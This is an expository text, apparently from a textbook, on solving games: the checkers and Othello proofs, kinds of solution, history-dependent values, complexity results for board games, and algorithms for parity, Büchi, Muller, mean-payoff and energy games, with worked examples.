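*Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues, 2007) proved that checkers is a draw. The project began in 1989 and combined forward and backward search. Working backwards, it solved all 39 trillion positions with at most ten pieces and compressed the results into 237 gigabytes. Players must capture when they can, so games soon reach one of these positions.

The forward search used proof-number search to choose positions for other programs to solve. These ran an alpha-beta search on each position first, then df-pn if that failed. The stored part of the proof has about 10^7 positions, and solving each one meant searching about 10^7 more. The forward search therefore examined about 10^14 positions, or one for every five million in the game.

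The proof mostly required bounds on the values of positions, not exact values. Black moves first and has seven possible moves. One of them gives Black at least a draw against each of White's seven replies, and White can get at least a draw after each of the other six. To establish this, Schaeffer and colleagues had to solve only 19 of the roughly 300 three-move openings.

They also used a threshold, t, to decide where to search first. The alpha-beta program gave each unsolved position an estimated score. The search initially counted scores of at least t as wins and scores of at most −t as losses, and built a proof outline on that assumption. It then raised t step by step, replacing estimates with proofs, until no estimates were left.

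### Othello

In Othello, the payoff is the difference between the players' disc counts, from −64 to 64. Takizawa (2023), in *Othello is Solved*, proved that the game is a draw, using a modified version of the Othello program Edax on a computer cluster.

The game starts with 60 empty squares. Takizawa listed the 2,958,551 positions with 50 empty squares and at least one legal move, counting mirror images and rotations as the same position. Edax estimated their values, and Takizawa selected 2,587 whose estimates, if correct, would together prove that the game is a draw. Proving these estimates required solving 1,505,367,525 positions with 36 empty squares. Edax searched about 1.5 × 10^18 positions in total, about one for every seven billion in the game, and all 2,587 estimates were correct.

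Most of these searches did not compute an exact score. A search with limits of −1 and +1 only finds whether a value is negative, zero or positive, which answers the threshold questions for 0 and 1 together. For many positions Takizawa used limits of −3 and +3 instead, so that the results would still be useful if the value of the game was −2. Much of the computing time went into positions where one side seemed far ahead, which the proof had to include because an estimate of a large lead can be wrong.

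### Knowing the value and knowing every best move

It is sometimes possible to prove which player can win a game without finding a winning strategy. In Hex, players take turns filling cells on a board, and each tries to connect two opposite sides. A draw is impossible. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could fill any cell and then follow that strategy, because an extra cell never hurts. So the first player must have a winning strategy, but nobody knows one for large boards.

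The checkers and Othello results include strategies, but they are weak solutions, which need only secure the value of the starting position. If the opponent blunders in a drawn game, a program may therefore miss the win and only draw. A strong solution covers every position. In *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 ConnectFour on Consumer Grade Hardware*, Böck (2025) worked back from full boards to produce an 89.6-gigabyte strong solution for Connect Four.

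*Semi-Strongly Solved* (Takizawa, 2024) proposed a kind of solution between weak and strong. The solution covers every position that can arise when one player always makes a fixed best move and the opponent makes any legal move. A program that uses it from the start of the game gets the best possible result after any mistake by the opponent, but has no guaranteed answer for positions that its own moves could never have produced.

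| Positions involved | Othello on a 6 by 6 board | Connect Four |
|---|---|---|
| Weak solution | 1.3 billion | 96 million |
| Semi-strong solution | 43 billion | 499 million |
| Strong solution | more than 4.4 trillion | 4.5 trillion |

The first two Connect Four figures are optimistic, because Takizawa used Böck's solution to put the moves in the best order. For Othello, a playing program needs only 97 million of the 43 billion positions, and the rest are needed to prove that the stored values are correct.

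### When the result depends on the history

A transposition table assumes that a position has the same value however the players reached it. Repetition rules can break this assumption, a difficulty known as the graph-history interaction problem. The following example is based on one in Kishimoto and Müller (2004), *A General Solution to the Graph History Interaction Problem*. Max loses if a position repeats:

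- At A, Max moves to B or C.
- At B, Min moves to E or ends the game with a loss for Max.
- At C and at H, Min has only one move, from C to H and from H to E.
- At E, Max moves to H or ends the game with a win.

Max wins by moving to C, since Min must then move to H and from there to E, where Max ends the game. But suppose a program first searches the line A, B, E, H. The only move from H goes back to E, which repeats a position, so the program stores H as a loss for Max. It then finds that B is also a loss. When it tries C, it finds the stored loss for H and wrongly concludes that Max loses from A.

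In this game H has a single correct value, a win for Max. The attractor algorithm finds it by working back from the win at E. The error comes from storing a result that was true only because play had already passed through E.

Some rules make a position's value depend on the history of play. Suppose that repeating a position is illegal and a player without a legal move loses. Max's only move is from D to C, and Min's only move is from C to D. If play reaches C first, Min moves to D and Max loses, because returning to C would repeat a position. If play reaches D first, Max moves to C and Min loses for the same reason. C is a win for Min in the first case and for Max in the second, so a table with one value per position cannot be correct. The Chinese rules of Go include a no-repetition rule of this kind.

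Kishimoto and Müller report that treating each path to a position as a separate position made searches over 1,000 times larger when another group solved Go on a 4 by 4 board. Their method stores a code for the path along with any result that involved a repetition. If the search reaches the position by another path, the program replays the stored winning moves to check that they still work. Results that involved no repetition need no check. The checkers project used an improved algorithm of this kind.

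Under full chess rules, the result can also depend on castling rights, en passant captures, the fifty-move count and earlier repetitions, so the arrangement of pieces is not enough to define a state. When the chess program in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) merged only positions that agreed on everything relevant, it avoided less than 0.2% of its evaluations.

### Short rules and exponentially large graphs

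The attractor algorithm takes time proportional to the size of the graph, which for chess is far larger than the few pages of rules and one position needed to describe the game. Each square is either empty or holds one of six kinds of piece in one of two colours, so four bits can record its 13 possible states. An 8-by-8 board therefore needs about 256 bits and has about 10^71 arrangements, most of them illegal. A 16-by-16 board needs only four times as many bits but has about 10^285 arrangements.

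Computer scientists call such a description succinct. Papadimitriou and Yannakakis showed that problems that are P-complete on a graph written out in full typically become EXPTIME-complete when the graph is described succinctly, as *The complexity gap in the static analysis of cache accesses* (2022) explains. EXPTIME is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer in exponential time, and a complete problem is one of the hardest in its class.

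Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that chess on an n by n board is EXPTIME-complete. The problem is to decide whether White can force a win from a given position, with one king per side and more of the other pieces on larger boards. According to *Regular Boardgames* (2017), in the positions they built, either White wins or Black forces a draw by repetition. *Playing Games with Algorithms* points out that the result is a true lower bound. No polynomial-time algorithm can solve n by n chess, whatever the answer to P versus NP, because some problems in EXPTIME have no such algorithm and every problem in EXPTIME translates into n by n chess.

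The theorem concerns growing boards and arbitrary positions. Ordinary chess has a fixed number of positions, so a finite table could hold the answer for each one, and the theorem doesn't rule out a simple strategy from the usual starting position. A game with a huge graph can also be easy. Fraenkel (2006) gives the example of nim, in which players take objects from heaps. Even moderately large versions have more moves than chess, but the winning strategy is very easy.

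For both chess and checkers on n by n boards, the difficulty depends on how the rules stop long games:

| Rule | Complexity |
|---|---|
| A draw after a polynomial number of moves without progress | PSPACE-complete |
| No limit on the length of play | EXPTIME-complete |
| No position may occur twice | EXPSPACE-complete |

PSPACE and EXPSPACE are the classes of problems that a computer can solve with polynomial and exponential memory, respectively. With the draw rule, every game has polynomial length, so a search needs only polynomial memory, because it stores only the line of play it is examining. Othello on an n by n board is also PSPACE-complete, and its games have polynomial length because each move fills a square. A no-repetition rule makes every game finite too, but a game can still last exponentially many moves, and the legal moves at each point depend on which positions have already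 occurred.

J. M. Robson proved the EXPSPACE results in 1984 and asked whether Go with a no-repetition rule is equally hard. In *Go under Chinese Rules with a Succinct Game History*, Bläser and Czerner (2026) proved that Go is equally hard if the input includes a logic circuit that recognises every earlier board position. This circuit can be small even after exponentially many moves. It is still unknown whether Go is as hard when the input gives only the current position.

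## Solving win-or-lose games that never end

A print server is meant to run indefinitely, so we can't judge it by a final state. In games that model such systems, every position has at least one outgoing move, so every play is infinite. A winning condition specifies which plays Max wins. Repeated use of the attractor algorithm solves all the games in this section, and for the most important conditions the winner needs only a positional strategy.

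### Safety, Büchi and parity conditions

Suppose Max controls the server and Min controls everything that can happen to it. The server takes one job at a time, and each position records whether a job is waiting.

| Condition | Max wins if the play | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | never enters a given set | the server never prints one user's job for another |
| Büchi | visits a given set infinitely often | the server is free again and again, so it finishes every job |
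| coBüchi | visits a given set only finitely often | the printer eventually stops jamming |
| Parity | has an even number as the largest priority that occurs infinitely often | jams eventually stop, and the server finishes every job |

For a parity condition, every position has a whole number called its priority. In the example, a position has priority 1 if a job is waiting, 2 if the server is free and 3 if the printer is jammed. If jams keep occurring forever, the largest priority that keeps occurring is 3, and Max loses. If they stop, Max wins exactly when 2 keeps occurring. Priority 4 could mark a full repair, and Max would then win despite endless jams as long as full repairs also kept occurring.

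A Büchi condition is a parity condition with priority 2 on the given set and 1 elsewhere, and a coBüchi condition is one with priority 3 on the set and 2 elsewhere. Parity conditions also cover far more complicated requirements. *The Computational Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2026) explains that one can translate any requirement in linear-time temporal logic, a standard language for specifying programs, into an automaton with priorities. The automaton reads the play and keeps a finite record of it. Combining its states with the positions of the game graph gives a parity game.

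Safety games need only one attractor. Min wins from Min's attractor to the forbidden set, and Max wins from everywhere else.

### Büchi games

In a Büchi game, forcing one visit to the target set is not enough, because Min may be able to prevent a second. The following algorithm removes positions from which Min can eventually keep the play away from the targets:

1. Compute Max's attractor to the target positions in the current graph. If it contains every position, Max wins from all of them, and the algorithm stops.
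2. Otherwise, compute Min's attractor to the positions outside Max's attractor. Min wins from all of these positions.
3. Remove them from the graph and return to step 1.

If the algorithm stops in step 1, Max can force a visit to a target from every remaining position. After each visit Max can force another, so the visits never end. Min can't escape to a removed position, because Min has no moves into its own attractor from outside.

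In step 2, Min first forces the play out of Max's attractor and then keeps it out. Max may be able to move to a position that the algorithm removed in an earlier round, but Min wins there too, and the play can move to positions from an earlier round only finitely many times. Both players' strategies are positional.

The six-position graph below will also serve for parity games.

| Position | Who moves | Priority | Moves to |
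|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | Min | 4 | b or d |
| **b** | Max | 1 | a or c |
| **c** | Min | 2 | b or f |
| **d** | Min | 3 | a or e |
| **e** | Max | 2 | d |
| **f** | Max | 1 | c or e |

This example ignores the priorities for now and requires Max to visit a or c infinitely often. Max's attractor to these two targets also contains b and f, but not d or e, because Min can move from d to e and Max must then move back to d. Min's attractor to d and e also contains a, so the algorithm removes a, d and e. In the remaining graph, every move from b or f leads to c, which is a target. Max therefore wins from b, c and f.

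Every round except the last removes at least one position, so there are at most n rounds, where n is the number of positions. Each round takes time proportional to the number of edges, m, so the total time is O(mn). The same algorithm finds the value when the payoff is the highest number that occurs infinitely often, since the threshold games for that payoff are Büchi games.

### Zielonka's algorithm for parity games

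Wiesław Zielonka published a recursive algorithm for parity games in 1998, building on one that Robert McNaughton had devised for a wider class of games. It takes a game graph and returns the positions from which each player wins:

1. If the graph has no positions, stop.
2. Find the largest priority, d. The steps below are for even d. If d is odd, exchange Max and Min throughout.
3. Compute A, Max's attractor to the positions with priority d.
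4. Remove A and solve the remaining game with this same algorithm.
5. If Min wins from no position of that smaller game, Max wins from every position of the current graph. Stop.
6. Otherwise, let U be the set of positions from which Min wins the smaller game. Put A back and compute B, Min's attractor to U. Min wins from every position in B.
7. Remove B and solve the remaining game with this same algorithm. Its winners are also the winners in the current graph.

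Removing an attractor never leaves a position without a move, because every position outside it has a move that stays outside. Both A and B contain at least one position, so each recursive call works on a smaller graph and the algorithm must finish.

### Why one player always wins with a positional strategy

Martin's theorem implies that parity games are determined, but it allows strategies that depend on the whole history. In 1991, E. Allen Emerson and Charanjit Jutla, and independently Andrzej Mostowski, proved that positional strategies are enough. Bertrand and colleagues show that the result also follows from Zielonka's algorithm.

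The proof is by induction on the number of positions. Assume that from each position in every smaller game, one of the players has a positional winning strategy. As in the algorithm, let d be even.

Suppose the algorithm stops at step 5. Inside A, Max follows the attractor's moves towards priority d, and can make any move from a position with priority d. Outside A, Max follows the winning strategy for the smaller game. If the play visits A infinitely often, it also reaches d, the largest priority, infinitely often, so Max wins. Otherwise the play eventually stays outside A, where Max's strategy for the smaller game wins. The earlier moves don't matter, because a parity condition depends only on what happens infinitely often.

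If the algorithm reaches step 6, Min has a positional strategy that wins the smaller game from U. This strategy also works in the current graph because Max has no moves from U into A. From the rest of B, Min can force the play into U and then win.

After step 7, there are two kinds of position outside B:

- If Max wins the second smaller game from a position, the same strategy wins in the current graph, because Min has no moves from outside B into B.
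- If Min wins it from a position, Max may be able to escape into B, but Min wins there as well.

Each player's strategy combines strategies for separate parts of the graph. It never prescribes two different moves for the same position, so it is positional.

### A worked example

On the six-position graph, with the priorities in its table, the algorithm makes five calls on graphs that are not empty.

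| Call | Positions | Largest priority | Attractor to it | Winners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | a, b, c, d, e, f | 4, at a | Max's: a, b | Max: b, c, f; Min: a, d, e |
| **2** | c, d, e, f | 3, at d | Min's: d, e | Max: c, f; Min: d, e |
| **3** | c, f | 2, at c | Max's: c, f | Max: c, f |
| **4** | d, e | 3, at d | Min's: d, e | Min: d, e |
| **5** | b, c, f | 2, at c | Max's: b, c, f | Max: b, c, f |

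Call 1 starts with priority 4. Max can move from b to a, so b joins the attractor. Min can avoid a by moving from c to f and from d to e, so nothing else joins.

Call 2 solves the game without a and b. Its largest priority is 3, so the players swap roles. The only move from e is to d, so e joins Min's attractor. f doesn't join, because Max can move from f to c. Removing d and e leaves c and f for call 3, where the play alternates between priorities 2 and 1 and Max wins. Back in call 2, Max's attractor to c and f contains only c and f, because d and e have no moves to them. Call 4 then solves the game on d and e, where the play alternates between priorities 3 and 2 and Min wins.

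Call 1 now has U = {d, e}. Min can move from a to d, so a joins Min's attractor. Max can move to c from both b and f, so b and f stay out of the attractor. The only moves from c are to b and f, so c stays out too. Call 5 solves the remaining game on b, c and f. With a and e gone, Max must move to c from both b and f, and wins from all three positions.

Max's winning strategy is to move from b and f to c. The play then keeps returning to c and never reaches a priority above 2. Moving from b to a would be a mistake, even though b started in the attractor to priority 4, because Min would then move to d and on to e, and the play would reach priority 4 only once. Min's winning strategy is to move from a to d and from d to e. If Min moved from d back to a instead, the play would alternate between a and d, and Max would win with priority 4.

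### How the recursion can take exponential time

Each call can make two recursive calls, and the second may work on a graph with only one fewer position. Bertrand and colleagues derive a bound of O(mn^(d−1)) for priorities from 1 to d. The bound is polynomial for any fixed d, but exponential if d grows with the graph.

Gazda and Willemse (2013), in *Zielonka's Recursive Algorithm*, constructed simple games that take exponential time. Max owns every position, and game k has 3k of them:

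- The positions v₀ to v₂ₖ₋₁ form a chain with priorities from 2 to 2k + 1. Each has a single move to the one before it, and v₀ has a move to itself.
- Each of the positions u₁ to uₖ has priority 1, a move to itself and a move into the chain. The move from uⱼ goes to v₂ⱼ₋₁.

Max wins from every position by moving down the chain to v₀ and staying there, with priority 2. The algorithm starts at the other end by removing the top of the chain, which has an odd priority. This leaves uₖ with only its move to itself, so Min now wins from uₖ, but the algorithm has not yet computed this. It removes the new top of the chain, v₂ₖ₋₂, and solves the rest, which consists of game k − 1 and the isolated position uₖ. Because Min wins from uₖ, the algorithm then has to restore v₂ₖ₋₂, remove uₖ and solve the remaining game, which means removing v₂ₖ₋₂ again and solving game k − 1 a second time.

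Adding three positions therefore at least doubles the number of calls, so game k takes at least 2^k calls. A game with 90 positions takes more than a billion.

Splitting the graph at every call into strongly connected components, which are parts in which every position can reach every other, can speed up the algorithm. Gazda and Willemse proved that the algorithm then solves their first family in polynomial time. They also built a second family, again with 3k positions, whose graphs don't split and on which the algorithm still makes 2^k calls.

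Another remedy is to store the solution of every subgame. Oliver Friedmann found the first family of games on which Zielonka's algorithm takes exponential time. Solving each game in the family requires solving the two before it, so the number of calls grows like the Fibonacci numbers. In *Robust Exponential Worst Cases for Divide-et-Impera Algorithms for Parity Games*, Benerecetti, Dell'Erba and Mogavero (2017) point out that these games contain few different subgames, so storing solutions makes them easy. They construct games with exponentially many different subgames, on which both remedies fail, even in combination.

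Games that make Zielonka's algorithm take exponential time are rare in practice, where it is often among the fastest. Newer versions of the recursion run in quasi-polynomial time. *A Recursive Approach to Solving Parity Games in Quasipolynomial Time* (2021) reports experiments in which they became faster than the original on one of the hard families at a size of about 50. The exponential examples show a weakness in Zielonka's algorithm and don't show that parity games in general are hard. Parity games translate efficiently into stochastic games with perfect information, for which Kalai lists a polynomial-time algorithm.

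### Muller conditions and memory

A Muller condition gives each position a colour and lists some sets of colours. Max wins if the colours that occur infinitely often form one of the listed sets. Parity conditions are a special case, with priorities as colours. Every Muller game is determined, but the winner may need memory. For example, in the earlier game where Max had to visit both neighbours of a position infinitely often, Max had to alternate between them.

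Finite memory is always enough. The players can keep a list of the colours, ordered by how recently each one occurred, so a colour moves to the front whenever it occurs. If it was in place j, the move gets priority 2j if the first j colours form a listed set, and 2j − 1 if they don't. Colours that stop occurring sink to the back. If exactly j colours keep occurring, they eventually fill the first j places, and whichever colour is in place j keeps moving to the front. The largest priority that occurs infinitely often is therefore 2j if these j colours form a listed set, and 2j − 1 if they don't. This turns the Muller game into a parity game on a larger graph, whose positions combine an original position with a list.

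In the earlier game, let one neighbour be red and the other blue. We can ignore the position between them because every play visits it. The only listed set is {red, blue}. A move gets priority 1 if Max visits red when red is already at the front, and priority 4 if Max visits blue when blue is second. In the larger graph, Max can use the positional strategy of always visiting whichever colour is second, which means alternating between red and blue in the original graph.

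With d colours there are d! possible lists, or 3,628,800 for ten colours. Many conditions need less memory, but Bertrand and colleagues prove that parity conditions are the only Muller conditions for which positional strategies are always enough for both players.

Suppose the print server receives several kinds of request and must answer infinitely often every kind that arrives infinitely often. This requirement is called a Streett condition. Max may need memory to divide attention among the kinds of request, but if Min can win, Min can do so with a positional strategy.

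### Stopping at the first cycle

Stopping a parity game as soon as a position repeats might simplify it. The resulting play is a path leading to a cycle, and *Lasso Games* (Żyndul, 2026) compares two ways of scoring such plays.

In the loop version, only the largest priority on the first cycle decides the winner, and each position has the same winner as in the endless game. If Max has a positional strategy that wins the endless game, every cycle that can occur under it has an even largest priority, since otherwise Min could win by repeating that cycle forever. Max therefore also wins the loop version with this strategy. The same argument works for Min, and one of the two players always has such a strategy.

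In the lasso version, the path leading to the cycle counts too, so the winner depends on the largest priority in the whole play. This makes the game easy to solve. If the largest priority in the graph is even, Max wins from every position in Max's attractor to the positions with that priority, because one visit to any of them decides the winner. If it is odd, Min likewise wins from Min's attractor to them. One then removes the attractor and repeats the procedure on the rest of the graph, without solving any part twice.

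On the six-position graph, the lasso version has a different winner only at a:

| Starting position | Endless play or loop version | Lasso version |
|---|---|---|
| **a** | Min | Max |
| **b, c, f** | Max | Max |
| **d, e** | Min | Min |

From a, Min wants to move to d and then e, after which the play returns to d and stops. The largest priority on the cycle is 3, so Min wins the loop version. But the play began at a, which has priority 4, so Max wins the lasso version.

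Counting the whole path has the opposite effect when the payoff is an average of numbers on the edges. The loop version is again equivalent to endless play and has optimal positional strategies. For the lasso version, Żyndul proved that deciding whether Max can guarantee an average of at least 0 is PSPACE-complete. Max may also need a lot of memory. In one family of examples, Min chooses left or right at each of r places and then picks one of those places. Max has to return to the position that Min visited there, which ends the play before it crosses an edge worth −1. Since Min can pick any place, Max must remember all r choices, which takes 2^r memory states on a graph of 4r + 1 positions.

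## Solving games with average or discounted payoffs

Suppose a game never ends and each edge of its graph has a whole-number weight, which is the amount Min pays Max when a move uses that edge. If the weight is negative, Max pays Min. The payments usually have no finite total, so two other payoffs are common. The mean payoff is the long-run average payment per move. The discounted payoff is a sum in which later payments count for less. With either payoff, both players have optimal positional strategies, and one can compute the value by repeatedly updating one number per position.

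### Mean and discounted payoff

The mean payoff of a play is the limit of the average of its first k weights as k grows, but this average may not converge. For example, if a play alternates between blocks of zeros and blocks of ones, each twice as long as the one before, the average keeps moving between about 1/3 and 2/3. The payoff is then defined as either the lim inf or the lim sup of the averages. Bertrand and colleagues prove that the value of the game is the same under both definitions.

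The discounted payoff of a play with weights w₀, w₁, w₂ and so on is

(1 − λ)(w₀ + λw₁ + λ²w₂ + …)

where the discount factor λ is a number between 0 and 1. The factor 1 − λ in front ensures that a play whose weights are all 1 has payoff 1. With λ = 0.9, the first ten payments make up about 65% of the total weighting. The mean payoff, by contrast, stays the same if one changes any finite number of payments.

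### A game with two positions

| Position | Who moves | Moves |
|---|---|---|
| **x** | Max | stay at x for 1, or go to y for 4 |
| **y** | Min | return to x for −1, or stay at y for 2 |

If play starts at x, the positional strategies have these mean payoffs:

| | Min returns | Min stays |
|---|---|---|
| **Max stays** | 1 | 1 |
| **Max moves** | 1.5 | 2 |

If Max moves and Min returns, the payments alternate between 4 and −1, which gives an average of 1.5. If Min stays at y, Max receives 4 once and then 2 forever, for an average of 2. The saddle point is "move, return", so the value is 1.5. The value at y is also 1.5, because the extra payment of −1 at the start does not change the average.

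With a discount factor of 0.9, the same two strategies are optimal, but the values are about 1.63 at x and 1.37 at y. Max does better when play starts at x because the 4 comes first.

The table covers only positional strategies, so we still need a proof that they are enough here.

### Stopping at the first cycle

Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski introduced mean-payoff games in 1979 and proved that both players have optimal positional strategies. They compared the infinite game with a finite one that stops as soon as a position repeats. The payoff of the finite game is the average weight on the resulting cycle.

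The finite game lasts at most n moves, where n is the number of positions. Backward induction therefore gives its value, v, and an optimal pure strategy for each player, whose moves may depend on the path so far. In the example, staying at x ends the game with a payoff of 1. If Max moves to y, Min can close a cycle with average 1.5 or one with average 2, and chooses 1.5. Max prefers this to 1, so v = 1.5.

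Max can use the finite strategy in the endless game by recording the path and deleting each cycle as soon as it closes. The record then never contains a repeated position, so the finite strategy always prescribes a next move. Suppose the play goes from x to y, takes the loop at y once and returns to x. Max first deletes the loop, which has weight 2. The return to x then closes a cycle with weights 4 and −1, which Max also deletes, leaving only x in the record.

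Each deleted cycle could have ended the finite game, so its average is at least v. At any time, fewer than n moves remain undeleted. Let W be the largest absolute value of any weight. If r moves remain after k moves in all, the total payment is at least

(k − r)v − rW ≥ kv − 2nW

because v is at most W. The average is therefore at least v − 2nW/k, which tends to v as k grows. Min can hold Max to v in the same way, so the endless game also has value v. Björklund and Vorobyov (2007), in *A combinatorial strongly subexponential strategy improvement algorithm for mean payoff games*, credit this equivalence to Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski and use it in their own proofs.

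### Why positional strategies are enough

Björklund, Sandberg and Vorobyov published a simpler proof by induction in 2004. Bertrand and colleagues also give an inductive argument, which removes Max's choices one position at a time.

Let p be a position where Max has several moves. In the finite game that starts at p, Max moves from p only once, because returning to p ends the game. Max therefore needs only one of the moves from p, say e. If we delete the others, the finite game from p keeps its value v(p), and so does the endless game from p.

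If the endless game starts at another position, u, Max follows an optimal strategy until the play reaches p and then switches to one that uses only e at p. If the play never reaches p, Max gets at least v(u). If it does, v(p) must be at least v(u), because otherwise Min could have held Max below v(u) from p onwards, since the earlier moves don't affect the average. So Max gets at least v(u) in this case too.

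Deleting the other moves from p therefore does not change the value of any position. We can repeat this at Max's other positions until Max has one move at each. These moves form a positional strategy that is optimal from every starting position. The same argument with the roles exchanged gives Min an optimal positional strategy.

*The Complexity of Infinitely Repeated Alternating Move Games* (Velner, 2012) applies mean-payoff games to repeated games in which the players take turns to change their action, as when telecommunications companies respond to each other's prices. In matching pennies played this way, the players take turns choosing which side of their coin to show, and the payoff of each turn depends on the two sides showing. Max always makes the coins match, for a payoff of +1, and Min then makes them differ, for −1, so the average payoff is 0. This is also the value of ordinary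 matching pennies, but here neither player has to randomise.

### Thresholds and energy games

Subtracting t from every weight lowers every average by t, so Max can guarantee an average of at least t in the original game exactly when Max can guarantee at least 0 in the new one. If t is a fraction a/b, replacing each weight w by bw − a instead keeps integer weights as integers.

For t = 3/2, the weights in the example become −1 and 5 at x, and −5 and 1 at y. If Max moves to y, Min can either return to x, closing a cycle with sum 0, or stay at y, closing a cycle with sum 1. Max therefore wins at this threshold.

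Only finitely many thresholds need testing. If both players follow optimal positional strategies, the play reaches a cycle and repeats it forever. The value is the average of the weights on that cycle, so it is a fraction between −W and W with a denominator of at most n. Two different such fractions are at least 1/(n(n − 1)) apart, so binary search finds the right one in about log₂(n²W) tests. In the example, the candidates are the multiples of 1/2, although the players together could produce any average from 1 to 2. Max wins at 3/2 and loses at 2, so the value is 3/2.

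One can also ask the threshold question in terms of a budget. In an energy game, Max starts with some credit, adds the weight of each edge to it, and loses if the running total ever falls below zero. Max can keep the average at or above 0 exactly when some finite starting credit is enough to win the energy game:

- Suppose Max has a positional strategy that keeps the average at or above 0. No cycle that Min can close against it has a negative sum, since Min could otherwise repeat that cycle forever. After deleting the cycles from any stretch of play, fewer than n moves remain, so the total never falls by more than (n − 1)W. A credit of that size is enough.
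- Suppose a credit of c is enough. The weights of the first k moves then add up to at least −c, so their average is at least −c/k, which tends to 0.

The equivalence holds for games but not for single plays. Suppose a play has weight −1 at moves 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and weight 0 elsewhere. Its average tends to 0, but it eventually uses up any initial credit. Max can avoid such plays with a positional strategy.

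### Value iteration

In 1996, Uri Zwick and Mike Paterson published a method that computes the value without testing thresholds. It uses a game that stops after k moves, with the total payment as its payoff. Let vₖ(p) be the value of this game from position p, with v₀(p) = 0. To get vₖ₊₁(p), one adds the weight of each move from p to the value vₖ of the position it leads to, and takes the highest result if Max moves at p or the lowest if Min does.

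| Number of moves, k | Total from x | Total from y | Average from x | Average from y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | −1 | 4 | −1 |
| 2 | 5 | 1 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 7 | 5 | 1.75 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 16 | 14 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 151 | 149 | 1.51 | 1.49 |

The best first move in a short game can be wrong in the infinite game. With two moves left at x, Max should stay there for a payoff of 1, then take the payoff of 4 on the last move, when Min can no longer reply. In the infinite game, Max should move to y immediately.

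The average vₖ(p)/k differs from the true value v(p) by at most 2nW/k. Suppose Max plays an optimal positional strategy of the endless game for k moves. Every cycle formed during these moves has an average of at least v(p), and fewer than n moves lie outside the cycles, so the calculation from the first-cycle proof applies. In the example, the bound after 100 moves is 0.16 and the actual error is 0.01.

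Rounding then gives the exact value. After k = 4n³W moves, the error is at most 1/(2n²), which is less than half the smallest gap between two candidate fractions, so only one candidate is close enough. In the example, k is 128, the total from x is 193, and the average is about 1.508. The only multiple of 1/2 within 1/8 of this average is 1.5.

Each update processes every edge once, so finding all the values takes O(n³mW) time, where m is the number of edges. To find only which positions have a value of at least a given whole number, 4n²W updates are enough, which takes O(n²mW) time. Both bounds are pseudo-polynomial because they grow in proportion to W itself.

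Value iteration can start from any values, not only zeros. *Universal Complexity Bounds Based on Value Iteration and Application to Entropy Games* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2022) uses the fact that updating two sets of values never increases the largest difference between corresponding values. A different starting point therefore changes vₖ by at most a fixed amount, and its effect on vₖ/k shrinks to zero as k grows.

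### Computing the smallest sufficient credit

Later algorithms are faster because they solve the energy game. They compute c(p), the smallest credit with which Max can win from p, starting with an estimate of 0 at every position. A move with weight w to position q requires a credit of max(0, c(q) − w), using the current estimate for c(q). At Max's positions, c(p) becomes the lowest credit required by any move, and at Min's positions it becomes the highest. The algorithms repeat this until nothing changes. If an estimate rises above (n − 1)W, no finite credit is enough from that position.

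At threshold 3/2, the weights are −1 and 5 at x and −5 and 1 at y, and the numbers stop changing after one round. Max needs no credit at x but needs 5 at y, because Min can immediately return to x along an edge of weight −5.

At threshold 2, the weights are −1 and 2 at x, and −3 and 0 at y. The numbers keep growing:

| Round | Credit at x | Credit at y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 |

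The limit (n − 1)W is 3. After the third round, the credit needed at y exceeds this limit, so no credit is enough there. The credit needed at x soon exceeds it too, so Max cannot guarantee an average of 2 from either position.

Each number can rise at most about nW times, and each time the algorithm looks only at the edges into and out of that position. As in the attractor algorithm, a counter at each of Max's positions shows when the current number is not enough for any of its moves. Bertrand and colleagues show that the total time is O(nmW) if each addition counts as one step. For a graph with 1,000 positions, 2,000 edges and weights up to 1,000, this is about 2 × 10⁹ steps, whereas value iteration needs about 8 × 10¹² to answer the same question.

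Finding exact values takes longer, because testing a threshold with denominator b requires multiplying all the weights by b. Since b can be as large as n, each test may take O(n²mW) time, and binary search adds a factor of about log₂(n²W). For large graphs this is still faster than value iteration.

The credits also give Max a strategy of choosing the move that requires the least credit. As in games that end at positions with payoffs, choosing moves by value alone would not be enough, because Max could stay at x forever and receive only 1 per move.

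If positions have different values, Max should use at each position the strategy for the threshold equal to that position's value. The value of the current position then never falls during play, and it rises only finitely many times. After the last rise, Max follows one of these strategies forever and gets at least the average payoff that strategy guarantees.

### Other algorithms for mean payoff

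Vladimir Gurvich, Alexander Karzanov and Leonid Khachiyan published an algorithm before Zwick and Paterson did. It gives each position p a number φ(p), called a potential, and changes the weight of each edge from p to q from w to w + φ(q) − φ(p). The potentials cancel out around every cycle, so each cycle's total weight stays the same. The algorithm adjusts the potentials until each player need only choose the best immediate payment. At threshold 3/2 in the example, the potentials φ(x) = 0 and φ(y) = −5 change the weights to −1 and 0 at x, and to 0 and 1 at y. Max then chooses the 0 at x, and Min chooses the 0 at y. These potentials are the negatives of the smallest credits.

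Björklund and Vorobyov test whether Max can guarantee an average payoff above a given threshold. They subtract the threshold from every payoff, so that the average only has to exceed 0, and add an exit that Max can take from any of Max's positions for a payoff of 0. They then start with a strategy for Max and improve it step by step. At each step, they compute the lowest total payoff with which Min can reach the exit, then switch Max to moves that increase this total.

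With a threshold of 1, the weights in the example are 0 and 3 at x, and −2 and 1 at y. Max first plans to take the exit from x. The lowest totals are then 0 from x and −2 from y. Moving from x to y would give 3 − 2 = 1, which is better than 0, so Max switches to that move. Every cycle now has a positive sum and Min can no longer reach the exit. Max can therefore guarantee an average above 1 from both positions.

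With this method, Max loses when the average is exactly 0. To make this a win for Max, one can replace each weight w by (n + 1)w + 1, which makes the sum of a zero-sum cycle positive and keeps the sign of every other simple cycle's sum. *A symmetric recursive algorithm for mean-payoff games* (Ohlmann, 2026) uses nw + 1 instead, but this would change the sum of a cycle through all n positions from −1 to 0.

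The table gives bounds for testing one whole-number threshold.

| Algorithm | Running time |
|---|---|
| Value iteration | O(n²mW) |
| Smallest sufficient credits | O(nmW) |
| Potentials | O(m2^(n/2) log W) |
| Strategy improvement by Björklund and Vorobyov, with random choices | 2^O(√(n log n)) log W |

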